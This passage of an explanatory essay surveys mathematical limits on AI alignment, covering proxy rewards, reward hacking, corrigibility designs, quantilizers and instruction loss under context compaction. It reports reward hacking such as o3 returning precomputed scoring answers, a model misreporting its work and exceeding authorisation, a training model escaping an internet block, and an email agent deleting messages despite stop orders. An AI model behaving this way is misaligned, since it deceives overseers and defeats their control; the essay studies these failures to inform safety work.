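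The upper bound depends on a doubtful step in Nayebi's proof, which is that as long as the agents disagree, one of them will soon receive a message that rules out some states. This is true of agents who start with the same beliefs, but it can fail for agents who don't. For example, a coin lies under a cup, and the owner is 90% sure that it shows heads, while the robot is 60% sure. Each knows what the other believes, and neither has any evidence that the other lacks. They could repeat their estimates forever without learning anything, and they would still disagree, although lifting the cup would settle the question.

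### When the agents have limited computation

Real agents need computation to interpret a message. Nayebi's bounded agents can evaluate an objective in a given state and draw random samples from another agent's beliefs. To interpret a message, an agent simulates the sender with, say, 100 samples. But the sender's message depended on its own simulation of the first agent, so each sample requires another 100, and so on back through the conversation. After ten messages, that makes 100^10, or 10^20, samples. Nayebi's bound on the time this method takes grows exponentially with the number of states when the agents start with different beliefs.

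The computation required can be enormous even when the agents start with the same beliefs. In Nayebi's example, two agents discuss one objective, with ε and δ both at 1/2, and they must be hard to distinguish from perfect reasoners. His formula gives about 10^(10^13.28) calls to the two basic abilities. That number has about 19 trillion digits, compared with 80 for his figure for the number of atoms in the universe, 4.8 × 10^79.

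This is an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't prove that agreement requires that much computation. By Aaronson's formula, two perfectly rational agents would need about eight messages to agree within the same tolerance. Nearly all the computation goes into imitating perfect reasoning through simulations within simulations, which people don't do when they reach a rough agreement.

Nayebi proves a minimum number of samples for methods that rely on this kind of sampling. Two agents may disagree only about a very rare state, and they can't discover the disagreement without drawing that state. If their prior distance is ν, they need on the order of 1/ν samples, so a difference of one in a billion takes about a billion samples. In the worst case, ν shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. For the ten-sensor robot, which has 1,024 states, the agents would then need about 10^445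 samples. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure while defeating the measure's purpose, is inevitable somewhere in a large space of states. He advises overseers to concentrate on the states that matter most for safety.

However, a difference of 10^-445 in probability changes an expected score by at most that much, so the agents' overall estimates already agree to within any sensible ε. The theorem matters more for states that are rare but worth worrying about, such as a one-in-a-billion disaster.

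### Are "all human values" too many?

The general lower bound grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. Three agents with a million unrelated objectives would need to exchange about 60 million bits, or 7.5 megabytes. The bound becomes astronomical only if the number of objectives does, as when each of 2^100 states has an objective unrelated to all the others.

Nobody has 2^100 independent values. In the simple case with random numbers, each agent needs about 6.6 bits of private information per objective, so 2^100 objectives would take more than 8 × 10^30 bits. A human brain holds at most 590 terabytes, or 4.7 × 10^15 bits, by the synapse estimate. A person could have an opinion about each of 2^100 situations only if her brain generated those opinions from a much smaller store of information, so they would not be independent.

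Agents can need far less communication when their objectives share structure. Suppose all 2^100 objectives are weighted averages of the same 30 concerns, such as safety and privacy, and the agents know the weights. Once they agree on each concern to within 0.01, they also agree on every average to within 0.01. By the formula for the general bound, this takes about 1,800 bits instead of 8 × 10^31. If the agents don't know the weights, they have to communicate those as well, which takes few bits only if the weights follow some rule. Yudkowsky's argument that human values are complex is a reason to expect far more than 30 concerns, but not 2^100.

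The agents also don't have to settle everything in advance. If an assistant raised one new, unrelated objective every second for a century, the three agents would settle about 3.2 billion. The same formula gives 24 gigabytes of communication, so memory would not be the problem. But people would have trouble keeping up. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits a second, so a person who did nothing else for a century could convey about 3 × 10^10 bits, or 4 gigabytes.

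Nayebi is therefore right that nobody could dictate a separate answer for every possible situation. But a language model can also learn about values from the trillions of words in its training data. Those words are communication from people too, and they contain far more bits than anyone could convey in a lifetime.

### A trilemma in learning from human feedback

In *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) make a related claim about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. Sahoo and colleagues argue that the method can't have all of the following properties at once.

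- It is representative, meaning that its estimate of how people value the system's behaviour is within ε of the average for the whole population.
- It is tractable, meaning that the data and computation it needs grow only polynomially.
- It is robust, meaning that the system still behaves acceptably with probability at least 1 − δ when circumstances change or someone tries to manipulate it.

The stated bound for being both representative and robust is on the order of κ·2^d/(ε²nδ) operations, where d is the number of features that describe the context, n is the size of the population and κ is a further factor. The term 2^d is the number of combinations of d yes-or-no features. The bound treats each combination as a separate case, as a lookup table does, so it doesn't account for any pattern in what people want.

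The evidence for this bound is weak. Sahoo and colleagues say they prove it, but the main text contains no derivation. They describe their calculations as "complexity sketches" that may overstate the resources needed in particular settings, and they report no experiments. The formula also has the population in the denominator, so a larger population would make the task easier, which is the opposite of what they argue.

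The numbers also don't support the claimed "scaling wall" at about 50 features and a million people. At that size, with κ = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 1.1 × 10^16 operations, less than a ten-billionth of what the largest AI training runs of 2025 used. With 100 features, it gives 1.3 × 10^31 operations, which no computer could perform today.

Being representative in this sense is also easier than they suggest, because it requires only an accurate average. If everyone rates a system's behaviour from 0 to 1, a random sample of about 26,500 people is enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Sahoo and colleagues make a stronger case against current practice. They report that developers typically use between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, mostly from people with similar backgrounds, and combine them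 in ways that favour the majority.

An accurate average can also hide a conflict. In their example, people in San Francisco find a direct answer helpful, while people in Tokyo find the same answer rude. They cite a 2024 proof by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues that a single reward cannot represent such divided preferences, so storing that reward more precisely would not help. A chatbot that knew whom it was talking to could give each person a suitable answer, but a decision that affects both groups can't be tailored in this way.

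Sahoo and colleagues suggest that developers could relax the requirements by aiming for about 30 core values, such as human rights, instead of a million cultural preferences, or by defending only against plausible attacks. For the most important applications, developers could accept exponential growth in the resources needed.

### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi also recommends a small set of values, and his 2025 talk describes one for a corrigible agent, meaning an agent that lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent has five objectives, in order of priority:

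1. Defer to people, which includes waiting for approval and obeying an order to shut down.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth, in the narrow sense of saying only what follows from its own observations.
4. Keep its impact low, judged by how much an action would change what it could achieve later.
5. Do its task well.

A higher objective always takes precedence, so the agent may not disable its off switch, no matter how much that would help with its task. Designers can achieve this with weights if the task score has a maximum. Suppose the task is worth at most 1 point, and disabling the switch always lowers the score on the second objective by at least 0.1. If that objective has a weight of 20, disabling the switch loses at least 2 points, which is more than the agent could gain on the task. If the task score had no maximum, a large enough reward could outweigh any fixed penalty.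 Nayebi identifies this as the weakness of an earlier proposal to penalise agents for resisting shutdown.

Another earlier proposal was to make the agent uncertain about what people want, giving it a reason to accept correction. Nayebi objects that such an agent might manipulate the evidence, for example by drugging people so they report being satisfied. In his design, the objectives for truthfulness and low impact discourage such manipulation, and the agent has to defer to people in any case.

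Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, corrigible behaviour is the agent's best policy in a simplified game. In this game, a person can switch the agent off, and each may know things that the other doesn't. The guarantee holds whatever the person does, and Nayebi extends it to several steps and to new agents that the first one creates.

The theorem assumes that the agent has these objectives and acts on them optimally. Developers would have to turn words like "impact" into scores that a machine can learn, and Nayebi leaves open whether they can do this at scale without making the agent much less useful. He suggests approximations for a coding or web agent, such as a classifier that flags actions needing approval, together with safety audits over short periods.

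Limiting the objectives to five also doesn't reduce the number of states. The agent still has to recognise a misleading statement or a harmful side effect in untested circumstances. Five objectives over 2^100 states can still take 5.7 × 10^31 bits if the agents use a method in the restricted class, so Nayebi wants developers to concentrate on extreme and dangerous situations.

Corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Nayebi can show that the agent benefits people only if its overseer is vigilant. A careless overseer might leave the agent running while it does damage, or switch it off while it is preventing damage. In the second case, an agent that ignored the switch would do more good.

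## How accurate does an approximation of human values have to be?

Nayebi's five objectives leave out most of what people care about, and any longer list or trained model of human values will contain mistakes. A finite approximation is enough if small mistakes do little damage, but if any mistake can ruin the outcome, only an exact specification is safe and the case that alignment is impossible is much stronger.

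### Fragile value and the basin of corrigibility

Yudkowsky defended the pessimistic answer in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argues that human value has many dimensions, and that losing just one of the critical ones would make the future worthless. As he puts it, "A single blow and all value shatters". His main example is boredom. Suppose an AI has every human value except the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It searches for the best possible experience, finds it, and repeats it until the end of time. According to a later summary of the essay, such a future would look dull, flat, pointless or empty.

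Some of the essay's first readers were not convinced. One pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue scored positions with a formula of 8,000 parts. Engineers who lost the formula could build a new one, because they would still know that the aim was to win. Another reader replied that human values serve no further aim, so the parts themselves are what we want. That is a good answer for an AI that has lost all contact with people. An AI that can still ask people questions could check a new formula against their answers, similar to how Deep Blue's engineers could check theirs by seeing whether it won games. A third reader agreed that relentlessly optimising an imprecise goal would probably produce a dull universe, but only if a single agent gained an overwhelming advantage over all others.

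*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Christiano's argument that an AI doesn't need exact values if it is corrigible. An agent generally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so an error in those preferences will persist or grow from one generation to the next. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences, even if it knows those preferences only roughly. Christiano therefore thinks corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a system that starts out roughly corrigible will tend to become more corrigible.

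Suppose a system starts with an error of 10 units, each round of correction removes half the error, and each update adds 1 unit of new error. The error falls from 10 to 6, then 4, then 3, and eventually settles at 2. If the system resists correction, the error instead grows by 1 every round. Developers can therefore tolerate a large initial error, as long as it doesn't make the system resist correction.

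*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract picture of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find a problem, understand it and fix it. If so, the pull towards the target comes largely from the engineers, and it disappears when they can't find or understand a problem. The pull also fails if the system changes the target. For example, an assistant might explain its ideas so persuasively that its owner adopts a mistaken view of what she wants and sees nothing to correct. Nobody has measured how broad the basin is.

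Yudkowsky and Christiano are partly talking about different systems. Yudkowsky has in mind a very powerful agent that pursues a fixed goal without limit, while Christiano has in mind a system that people keep correcting. Both can be right, and several mathematical results help show where one case turns into the other.

### Leaving out a feature

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose proxy objective includes only some of the features people value. All the features compete for the same resources, so the robot can't increase one forever without reducing another.

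For example, suppose a household robot can spend the family's savings on cleaning. Let c be the cleanliness of the house and s the family's savings, in units such that c + s can be at most 4. The family values the result at

U = 2 − 2^−c − 2^−s,

so each extra unit of either is worth half as much as the one before. The owner tells the robot to maximise cleanliness and forgets to mention savings. Negative savings are debts.

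| Cleanliness (the proxy) | Savings | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 10 | −6 | −62.00 |

The robot's first purchases help the family, but later ones ruin it, and the proxy rises throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any proxy that omits a feature eventually does this kind of harm under two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states worth at least any given amount must form a closed and bounded set.) Diminishing returns, as in the example, are typically enough to meet this condition. The second is that an omitted feature can fall far enough. If no bank will lend to the family, its savings stop at zero and it ends up where it started, at 0.94. A finite world always limits how far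 a feature can fall, but reaching that limit may be catastrophic.

Giving a feature the wrong weight does much less damage in this example than leaving it out. If the robot optimizes for both features but gives cleanliness 1.5 times its proper weight, it stops at a cleanliness of 2.29 and savings of 1.71. The result is worth 1.49, only 0.7% below the best possible value. The weight has to be wrong by a factor of 16 before the family gains nothing from the robot. LessWrong compares values to a phone number, where one wrong digit reaches a stranger, so the comparison fits omissions better than inaccurate weights.

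Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The robot could leave every unmentioned feature as it is, which prevents the damage but requires it to recognise features that nobody has told it about. Alternatively, the owner could keep changing the proxy, without ever giving the robot a complete account of her values. At the start, a little more cleanliness is worth 16 times as much to her as a little more savings, so she asks for cleanliness. She checks regularly and stops the robot when a little more of either is worth the same to her, which happens at the best point in the table.

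This result supports Christiano's side, but it holds only if the robot does not waste resources, does not interfere with the owner's corrections, and changes the world slowly compared with how quickly she reacts. If the robot might destroy any amount of savings for a tiny gain in cleanliness, the owner's safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

### Proxies that nobody can hack

A stricter requirement is that raising the proxy score should never make things worse, however the robot does it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy score but lowers the true score.

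In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner likes better, so it is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen.

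This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on half the days. Its average proxy score is 0.5 and its average true score is 1.5. If it instead skips the kitchen and cleans the attic on 60% of days, the proxy score rises to 0.6 while the true score falls to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, if the robot can choose any probabilities for its actions, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, and trivial ones that rate all behaviour equally. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank behaviour differently, some small change in behaviour always raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only behaviour that already scores well on the proxy doesn't help, because the same changes are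 possible there.

The theorem doesn't apply to a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such set whose policies don't all behave alike, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable even though it ranks the policies differently from the true reward. A machine with finite memory has only finitely many policies, so such a proxy must exist for it. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the proxy is any simpler than the true reward. For some true rewards, the only proxy that removes distinctions between policies without adding new ones is the trivial one, which ranks all policies equally.

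Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts opportunities that no training process would ever find. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it doesn't matter that its proxy gives no credit for doing so. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test. It starts with a baseline, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that baseline. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to worse results than the baseline. This sets a finite standard, which is to do no worse than people already do.

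A proxy with a small error can still fail this test if it rewards a means as if it were an end. Suppose a robot deserves 100 points for every parcel it delivers, but the proxy adds 5 points for each minute it holds one. A delivery takes ten minutes and the journey back takes 50. Under the proxy, a robot that delivers parcels earns 150 points an hour, while one that stands in the depot holding a parcel earns 300. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a similar example, in which even a small reward for an intermediate goal makes the best policy stay there forever. Diminishing returns protected the robot that overvalued cleanliness, but here the hundredth minute of holding a parcel earns as much as the first.

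### Errors in rare cases

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as an average over many examples, but the average error can be small even when the error in a rare case is large. If the average error is ε, the error in a case that makes up a share p of the examples can be as large as ε/p. With an average error of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model could be completely wrong about one case in a thousand. An optimiser searches for the highest scores, so it may well end up in those cases.

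In 2024 Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees good behaviour. But they also proved that for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic training distributions on which a policy can score well on the reward model and still do badly by the true standard. To keep the error below 0.1 for an answer that appears once in a million examples, a developer who knows only the average error needs to get that average below 10^-7, which is a finite requirement but hard to meet.

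The usual protection is to penalise a language model for moving too far from the model it started as. Developers measure the distance by KL divergence, in units called nats. For each of the new model's answers, they take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to give that answer than the old one was, then average the results.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that whether such a penalty works depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. The paper treats the proxy score as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

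Suppose the true values of possible plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a plan's score is its true value plus an error. If the errors follow the same curve and are independent of the true values, plans that score above 10 have an average true value of about 5.1, and a higher threshold raises that average. Now suppose instead that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. Plans that score above 10 then have an average true value of only 0.21. For plans that score above 100, the average is 0.02, hardly better than for a plan picked at random, because a very high score almost always comes from a very large error.

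Kwa and colleagues prove the same contrast for models trained with a KL penalty. When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make the true value as high as you like. When errors are heavy-tailed, some models get an enormous proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the original model, but are no better than it. A reward with an upper limit prevents this particular failure.

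Errors over a finite number of inputs can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but they can follow a heavy-tailed pattern over the whole range that matters. Kwa and colleagues looked for this pattern in the scores of two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings that the larger model overrated. A language model that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. These results are encouraging, but the reward models were small, and Kwa and colleagues say that real errors are probably not independent of the true value.

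### Measurements of over-optimisation

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

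They used two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the score would peak at 1.25 when the proxy picks from about 1,400 answers, and fall if it picks from more. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

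Larger proxies and more data gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. This is some evidence that more capable systems don't always exploit a proxy more, but both models were tiny by today's standards.

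The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale in September 2026. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, with 0.6 to 4 billion, learned from up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In their mathematical model, the true improvement can be at most

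σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks making the result worse.

If p is 0.01, then 300,000 comparisons support an improvement of at most 4.2 standard deviations, and a thousand times as much data raises the limit to only 5.6. The limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the amount of data, and experiments with the trained proxies closely matched this growth. Collecting more comparisons is therefore a slow way to approach near-perfect accuracy. The mathematical model assumes that each answer's value is independent of all the others, so learning about one answer doesn't help the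 system predict the value of another. Real values have more structure than that, but the close match between the model and the experiments suggests that these proxies gained little from it.

All of these experiments used a model as the final judge, whereas the evidence about frontier models comes from tasks with an automatic score. In June 2025 the research organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had hacked the score in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR suspected that the rates differed because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to speed up a program but instead found and returned the answer that the scoring code had already computed. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what users wanted, and it answered no every time. A more accurate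 description of the users' wishes would not have helped, because the model could already recognise that it was going against them.

### Choosing at random from the best plans

If extreme optimisation makes small errors dangerous, a system could optimise less. Jessica Taylor proposed a precise way to do this, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents as a safer alternative to agents that maximise. The motivating example is an AI that is supposed to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash.

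1. It starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as the plans that competent people would make.
2. It ranks the plans by their proxy score.
3. It picks one at random from the best fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities that the plans had in the trusted distribution.

A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the trusted level. Suppose q is 0.01, and a plan from the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. The quantilizer's chance is then at most one in 10,000, and it is that high only if all the disastrous plans are among the top 1%. This limit holds however inaccurate the proxy is, although a terrible proxy would make the quantilizer useless.

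A quantilizer's limit is stricter than a limit on KL divergence, because KL divergence is an average. Suppose a disastrous plan has a one in 10^12 probability in the trusted distribution. A system could choose it once in every thousand decisions, a billion times as often, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it at most once in 10^10 decisions.

A quantilizer's risk adds up over many decisions, and its benefits are limited. Over 10,000 separate decisions, the quantilizer in the example could cause up to one disaster on average, compared with 0.01 for trusted plans. If a task takes ten choices in a row and the quantilizer treats each one separately, the factor of 100 applies ten times and the limit on risk becomes meaningless. The same happens if the task needs a plan far better than people would normally come up with. Finding a plan that only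 one in 10^30 trusted plans can match would require a q of about 10^-30, and the formula would then allow certain disaster.

The trusted distribution may also be less safe than it looks. One trader selling a large number of shares is usually harmless, but a million copies of the same system might all sell at once. The developer has to estimate the trusted risk for the scale at which people will use the system.

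### Assuming the worst about what people want

A pessimistic system keeps several plausible accounts of what people want and judges each plan by the one that likes it least. If S is the set of plausible reward functions, it chooses the plan a with the highest value of

min R(a), over all R in S.

Suppose three reward models give plan A scores of 9, 9 and 2, and plan B scores of 6, 7 and 6. Plan A has the higher average, at 6.7 against 6.3, but a pessimistic system compares the plans' lowest scores and chooses plan B, whose lowest is 6, over plan A, whose lowest is 2. An error that makes one model score a plan too high therefore won't get that plan chosen unless all the other models share the error.

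Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Banghua Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, as long as the data cover the relevant cases well enough. They also cite experiments in which pessimism and groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation. In one experiment, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of reward models didn't eliminate reward hacking, because models with similar training sometimes made the same mistakes.

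Pessimism works if, for each bad plan, at least one account in the set rates it as bad, so the set doesn't have to contain an exact account of human values. But a larger set makes the system more cautious, and with enough accounts, every plan will be rated as bad by at least one of them. The system then needs a safe fallback. In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed an idealised agent that can hand decisions to a human mentor. They proved that, if the agent is pessimistic enough and its set of possible worlds meets certain assumptions, it will very probably never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. The agent requires far too much computation to run, and the guarantee doesn't cover kinds of harm that have already occurred.

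### What developers have accepted as adequate

Developers who release a model have to decide that its errors are tolerable, even if they don't state a tolerance. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company released a model with a high level of dangerous capability, for example in biology or cybersecurity. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework allowed the general release of such models only if a body within the company found the safety case adequate. Neither document gave a number for ε or δ, so an outsider couldn't use the rule of three to work out how many tests would be enough.

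OpenAI applied a standard of this kind in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, Astra didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and communicating with users about its work.

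Jain described the decision as a trade-off between making the model more persistent and making sure that it didn't do anything unsafe or unauthorised. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was better in that it was less likely to become "lazy" when a task was difficult. But if developers reward persistence and not restraint, a model can lose restraint, much as the robot pursued cleanliness at the expense of savings.

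The bar was well below perfection, since OpenAI had released the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which, Mint notes, the UK's AI Security Institute found more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The bar also depends on how people will use a model, because Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high one for models it releases to users. In the remarks that Rai and Mint report, Jain gave no figure for how often a model may exceed its authorisation, so outsiders can't easily tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

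A model that stays inside the company can also cause trouble, and the company then has to correct it quickly enough. On 20 September, another OpenAI model in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

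## Can a system with limited memory stay aligned as the world changes?

A system that is well aligned at release can still go wrong later. Its record of what people want may get lost or corrupted. It may keep the record intact but misapply it in a situation nobody foresaw. Or people may come to a better understanding of what is good, and someone will then have to revise the system's goal well. Limited memory affects these three problems in very different ways.

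### Copies that outvote errors

Any physical memory occasionally changes a bit by accident, for instance when a cosmic ray strikes a chip. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go by the majority. Suppose the household robot has three copies of its goal. Each has a probability p = 10^-3 of becoming corrupted in a day, and every night the robot repairs any copy that the other two outvote. The vote fails only if at least two copies go wrong on the same day, which has a probability of

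3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10^-6,

or about three in a million.

At that rate, the robot would lose its goal about once in 900 years. Every two extra copies make the risk nearly 300 times smaller, so with eleven copies the chance of losing the goal within a million years is about one in six million. If the goal takes up 810 gigabytes, as the language model with 405 billion parameters does, eleven copies fit into 9 terabytes. There are better codes than repetition, and in 1948 Claude Shannon proved that, for long messages, a fixed proportion of extra storage can make the chance of an error as small as you like.

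In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to protect calculations from errors in a similar way. Several devices carry out each step, and the majority answer goes on to the next step. If each device errs once in a thousand operations and the vote itself is reliable, 11 devices keep the chance of any error in 10^12 operations below one in a thousand, and 21 devices do the same for 10^24 operations. The number of devices needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the length of the calculation.

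All of this assumes the copies fail independently. Copies in distant places can survive a fire in one building, but not a fault in software they all share. If some common cause had a one-in-a-million chance each year of corrupting every copy, the goal would have a 63% chance of being lost within a million years, however many copies there were.

### A goal that lasts for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) build on error correction to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to preserve detailed goals and pursue them for at least millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for trillions of years, unless it met a more powerful alien civilisation.

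Writing preserves too little for this purpose. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology, because they didn't record enough of their views. A stored digital mind could answer such questions. If copies were spread across the Earth, and eventually across space, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could erase it.

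Finnveden and his co-authors make a claim about feasibility, and they warn that the same methods could preserve terrible values. They also assume that people can solve a fairly simple version of the alignment problem, given enough time. Somebody who thinks alignment is impossible will reject that assumption, so the argument won't persuade them that alignment is possible. It does show that a well-designed system doesn't have to fail by forgetting its goal.

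### Instructions lost from working memory

Today's AI agents can lose their instructions within a single session. A language model works from the text in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens. When the window is nearly full, the software that runs the agent usually has a model summarise the work so far and then replaces the original text with the summary, a process engineers call compaction.

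In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, asked an agent that used the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue's explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, was that her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Goldman (2026) reports that the same procedure had worked for weeks on a test inbox, and that Yue had to run to her computer to stop the agent. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it attempted to delete emails.

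Yue attributes the incident to compaction, but that explains only part of it. While the deletions were under way, she told the agent to stop three times within three minutes, and it carried on. The loss of her earlier instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored these new ones.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without permission before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the user's instruction in 25 sessions, and two of those had unauthorised deletions, compared with 28 of the other 75. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13, so having the instruction in context helped but was not always enough.

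Across a wider set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Most of the models were small or open, and many of the long conversations were shorter ones joined together. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied frontier models on long programming tasks. One task came with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary, two from the tenth, and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The losses grew because each summary builds on the last and nothing restores a lost rule. The models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

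In 44 real programming sessions, Salle and colleagues found that 81% of users' instructions survived the next compaction. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what not to do or touch. An agent can often recover the first kind by rereading the files it has written, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. The cheating in Salle and colleagues' tests began before the first compaction, so they did not find that lost rules made agents start cheating.

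Preventing these failures takes very little memory. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models and found that compaction raised the rate of rule violations from 0% to 30%. Keeping the rules outside the summary, which took about 47 tokens, brought the rate back to 0%. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of instructions. The list retained over 90% of the instructions, and in multiple-choice tests the main model then complied at least 93% of the time.

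A list like this can also outgrow the context window eventually. A user who gave one 47-token instruction every day for a century would produce 1.7 million tokens, more than the million or so that the largest models in Salle and colleagues' study can read at once. But the whole list would take up only about 7 megabytes on a disk. The agent would need judgement more than memory, to find the instructions relevant to its task and notice when a newer one replaces an older one.

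### Consulting the original system

A perfectly preserved goal doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a new situation. Error correction makes sure that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but learning can still change a system's goals even when the computer makes no errors. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and beliefs. If the same is true of an AI, new experience might occasionally shift its values. No general method can predict the result for every system that modifies itself.

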